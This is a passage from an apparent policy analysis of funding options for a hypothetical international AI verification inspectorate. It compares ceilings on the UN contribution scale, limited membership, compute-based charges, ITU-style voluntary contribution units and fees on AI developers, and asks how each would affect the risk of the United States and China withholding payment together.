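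A lower ceiling would be difficult to reconcile with the principle of capacity to pay, and this unfairness would probably cause more trouble than the money. Under a 10 percent ceiling, Japan would pay almost as much as the United States, which has four and a half times Japan's income. Japan's rate would be 74 percent above its share of world income, while the US rate would be 60 percent below. In 2000, Japan asked for a reduction when its rate was about 38 percent above its share of world income.

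Members could decide that security is worth paying for regardless of income. Smaller countries that depended on the inspectors might accept larger bills than they do at the UN. But poorer states argued at the IAEA that inspections mainly served the security of others, and they could make the same argument about inspections of American and Chinese data centres.

A private donor might cover the difference for a while, as Ted Turner did in 2001. Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks* reports that Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged to support the UN climate body's budget after the United States withdrew its contributions. The same budget kept the nominal US share at 22 percent and raised China's from 15 to 20 percent. A donor can stop giving at any time, and a wealthy donor to an AI inspectorate might own shares in the companies it inspects.

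A low ceiling would save the two largest payers money, but they might not want one. When Palme proposed a lower share in 1985, Washington was demanding more votes. A state that pays 10 percent has a weaker claim to control the budget than one that pays 22 percent, and the United States and China would both want a say over inspections on their own territory. If they paid 10 percent each but kept sole control of the budget, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, other governments would have to supply 80 percent of the money with no say over how it was spent.

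China would have another reason to object. The six US allies in the G7 (Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) now pay 25.8 percent of the UN regular budget, and under a 10 percent ceiling they would pay 35.6 percent. Their combined share with the United States would fall only from 47.8 percent to 45.6 percent, while China's share would fall by half. If China alone refused to pay, it would do much less damage than it could now, but the United States and its allies could still do almost as much if they refused together.

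Apart from any effect on withholding, a low ceiling has the advantage of giving China less reason to keep the inspectorate small. At 10 percent, China would pay half as much of any budget increase as it would at 20. But Japan and the European states would pay for most of the growth, which would give them more reason to oppose it.

### Fewer members, larger shares

These figures assume that every UN member joins. An AI verification body might start with far fewer members, and then its membership could matter more than its ceiling. The next table includes only ten states with large economies or AI industries and scales up their UN rates so that they total 100 percent.

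| Member | UN rate (%) | Ten members, no ceiling (%) | 22% ceiling (%) | 15% ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 31.5 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| China | 20.0 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| Japan | 6.9 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| France | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
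| Netherlands | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| India | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Herfindahl index | – | 2,075 | 1,481 | 1,219 |

Without a ceiling, the United States and China would pay 60 percent of the budget, and the body would lose 220 days of spending if both refused. A 22 percent ceiling would cut their joint share to 44 percent and the loss to 161 days. At the UN, the same ceiling lowers their joint share by less than three points. Even with the ceiling, the small body would depend on the two states slightly more than the UN does.

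The other eight members would pay the difference. Their rates would be twice what they are at the UN and 41 percent higher than in a ten-member body without a ceiling. A 15 percent ceiling would also push Japan and Germany up to the limit. At 10 percent, all ten members would have to pay the same rate to cover the budget. India would owe as much as the United States, and nine times its UN rate.

Recruiting more members would lower the combined American and Chinese share without a ceiling. If Italy, Russia, Australia, Spain and Brazil joined the ten existing members, that share would fall from 60 to 52 percent, and every existing member's rate would fall too. Adding dozens of very small contributors would make almost no difference to the shares, although it might give the body more legitimacy.

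The effect of membership also depends on whether both powers join. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, uses the UN scale with a 22 percent ceiling, according to a contribution table from the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025). The United States is not a party. Without it, China's uncapped rate would be at least 25.6 percent, so the ceiling limits China's share. An AI body that either power refused to join would be in the same position. It could no longer lose both contributions at once, but it could not inspect the absent state's data centres.

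### A joint limit on two payers

Members could limit the two largest payers' combined share, for example to 30 percent of the budget. The UN, the IAEA and the OPCW have no such rule. On the UN scale, cutting the two rates in proportion would leave the United States paying 15.7 percent and China 14.3 percent. The other members would pay 70 percent, the same as under a 15 percent ceiling, and would have the same objections.

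A joint limit on the two states' shares directly caps what the body would lose if both refused to pay, so members could set it to match the loss the body could absorb. One state could still become dominant, since shares of 25 and 5 percent would also satisfy the limit. The body would therefore still need a ceiling on each state's share to protect it if only one refused.

The limit would also make each rival's bill depend on the other's UN rate. If China's UN rate rose to 22 percent, each country would pay 15 percent of the AI body's budget. On a budget of $200 million, China would pay $1.4 million more and the United States $1.4 million less, even with no change in the US economy. Each government would have a small financial reason to dispute the other's income statistics.

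A rule that named the United States and China would be simple, but both could complain that it singled them out. A rule for "the two largest payers" would not always apply to them. In the ten-member body, a combined limit of 30 percent on the United States and China would leave Japan paying 17.5 percent, more than either, which would make Japan one of the two largest payers. If no two members may pay more than 30 percent together, at most one can pay more than 15, so the rule is close to an ordinary 15 percent ceiling.

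### Charging for computing power

Members could divide the cost by computing capacity instead of income, so that the states with the most AI hardware to inspect would pay the most. The OPCW already charges states for inspections of their chemical weapons. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would have the data to do this, because they would have to locate existing AI chips and track new ones. The draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

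This method would probably make joint withholding much more dangerous, because so much AI development takes place in the United States and China. Suppose the United States had 60 percent of the computing capacity under inspection, China 20 and everyone else 20. The two countries would pay 80 percent of the budget, and the body would lose 292 days of spending if both refused to pay. A formula that gave equal weight to computing capacity and the UN scale would still leave the two countries paying 61 percent.

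The United States would object first, because its rate would almost triple under the pure formula. A 22 percent ceiling would prevent that increase, but the other states, which together have a fifth of the hardware, would then have to pay 56 percent of the budget. Countries that host data centres for foreign companies might also refuse to pay for chips they do not own.

Chip production would be an even more awkward basis for dues. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would resist any scale that listed it as a separate payer. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for nuclear safeguards, but accepting inspections would not oblige it to pay dues.

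A charge on computing capacity would give states little reason to hide chips, because the sums are so small. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, a budget of $200 million would cost $20 a year for each one. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. A government that hid chips would more likely be trying to escape the limits on training than to avoid the charge.

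### Letting states choose what they pay

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite networks, lets each member choose how much to pay. Contributions are counted in units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year. The scale in ITU (2025), a letter to governments, runs from 40 units down to a sixteenth of a unit, and a state may also go above 40. Only the least developed countries and states with special permission can choose the two lowest classes.

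The choices for 2024–2027, from ITU's *Contributory Units* (2026), are very different from the UN scale.

| State | Units chosen | Share of all units (%) | UN rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Japan | 30 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Germany | 25 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| France | 21 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| China | 20 | 5.6 | 20.0 |
| Russia | 15 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 13 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The United States and China together pay only 15.4 percent of members' contributions to the ITU, which has no ceiling. The ITU therefore depends on the two countries less than the UN would with a 10 percent ceiling. Its Herfindahl index is about 415, roughly what it would be if 24 members paid equal shares. Japan, Germany, France, Russia and Saudi Arabia all pay a larger share than they do at the UN, but they chose their rates, so they have little ground to object.

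Some governments have volunteered to pay more. China has raised its contribution from 14 to 20 units since 2018, according to ITU's *Countries increasing their contributions*. At the 2022 conference, the United States went from 30 units to 35 and Brazil from 3 to 11. ITU's *Choice of Class of Contribution for Defraying the Union's Expenses* (2023) shows the total still rose by only 4 percent over the four years.

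The drawback is that nobody has to ensure that the contributions members choose add up to enough. According to ITU's *Methodology for Review and Revision of the Contributory Unit* (2026), the value of a unit has not risen since 2006, and the agency expects to leave some initiatives out of its regular budget. In August 2025 its head asked governments to raise their contributions or at least maintain them. Of the 42 that replied by the end of the year, none announced an increase and Venezuela announced a cut. Members were due to make their final choices at a conference in November 2026.

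Free choice also gives a large payer a lawful way to apply pressure, because it can threaten to pick a lower class next time. The ITU asks states to cut their units by no more than 15 percent at any one conference, and conferences are held every four years. A US cut of that size would remove about 1.5 percent of members' contributions, so the threat is mild if governments respect the request.

This system would work less well for a verification body than it does for the ITU. Governments want the ITU's services because their satellites and mobile networks depend on coordinated frequencies, but a government that disliked inspections could choose a small contribution and owe nothing more. The ITU's budget was about $190 million in 2024, close to that of the hypothetical AI body, and the United States paid about $13 million of it. On the UN scale, the United States would owe the AI body $44 million.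 If the United States and China each paid only about as much as the United States pays the ITU, the body would be hard to threaten financially, but it might not have enough money to inspect them.

### Fees on AI developers

AI companies could pay part of the cost instead of governments. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose compulsory sliding-scale fees, paid into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, so companies could not shop around for a lenient one. The proposal covers evaluators working under national law, mostly in the United States. Its models include the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 for government reviews of their products, and the US board that oversees company auditors, which can take legal action over unpaid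 fees.

Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to pay in advance and the fund to keep a protected reserve for incidents and repeat tests, which no funder could veto. Both features would help an international inspectorate survive late payment. An international body can charge businesses as well as governments, as the ITU does. In 2024 the ITU got 9.9 percent of its budget from companies, universities and other non-state members, and about 21 percent from charges such as satellite filing fees and sales of publications.

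Governments would still have to make the fees compulsory, because an international body cannot tax companies itself. American legislators would probably resist. Congress made the first payment under the Helms-Biden Act conditional on the UN imposing no taxes on Americans. Even if Congress passed the necessary law, it could later repeal it, and a government that collected the fees itself could keep the money.

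Suppose fees supplied 30 percent of the body's budget and governments paid the rest on the UN scale. The US and Chinese governments would together owe 29.4 percent of the budget. If companies from the two countries paid 80 percent of the fees, they would supply another 24 percent.

| If both governments refuse to pay | Income lost (%) | Days of spending lost |
|---|---|---|
| Their companies keep paying fees | 29.4 | 107 |
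| They also stop their companies' fees | 53.4 | 195 |

Fees would therefore reduce the danger of joint withholding only if they reached the body without passing through the two governments and neither government blocked them. In the worst case, the body would lose more than if it were funded on the UN scale alone.

What the body charged for would affect how steady its income was. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, so a fee on the largest runs would bring in nothing if the ban worked. An annual charge on the chips in monitored data centres would be more reliable, and $200 million is only about what 6,400 H100s cost in 2025. Companies could afford it, but a few large operators would probably pay most of it, and the inspectors would then depend on the firms they inspected.
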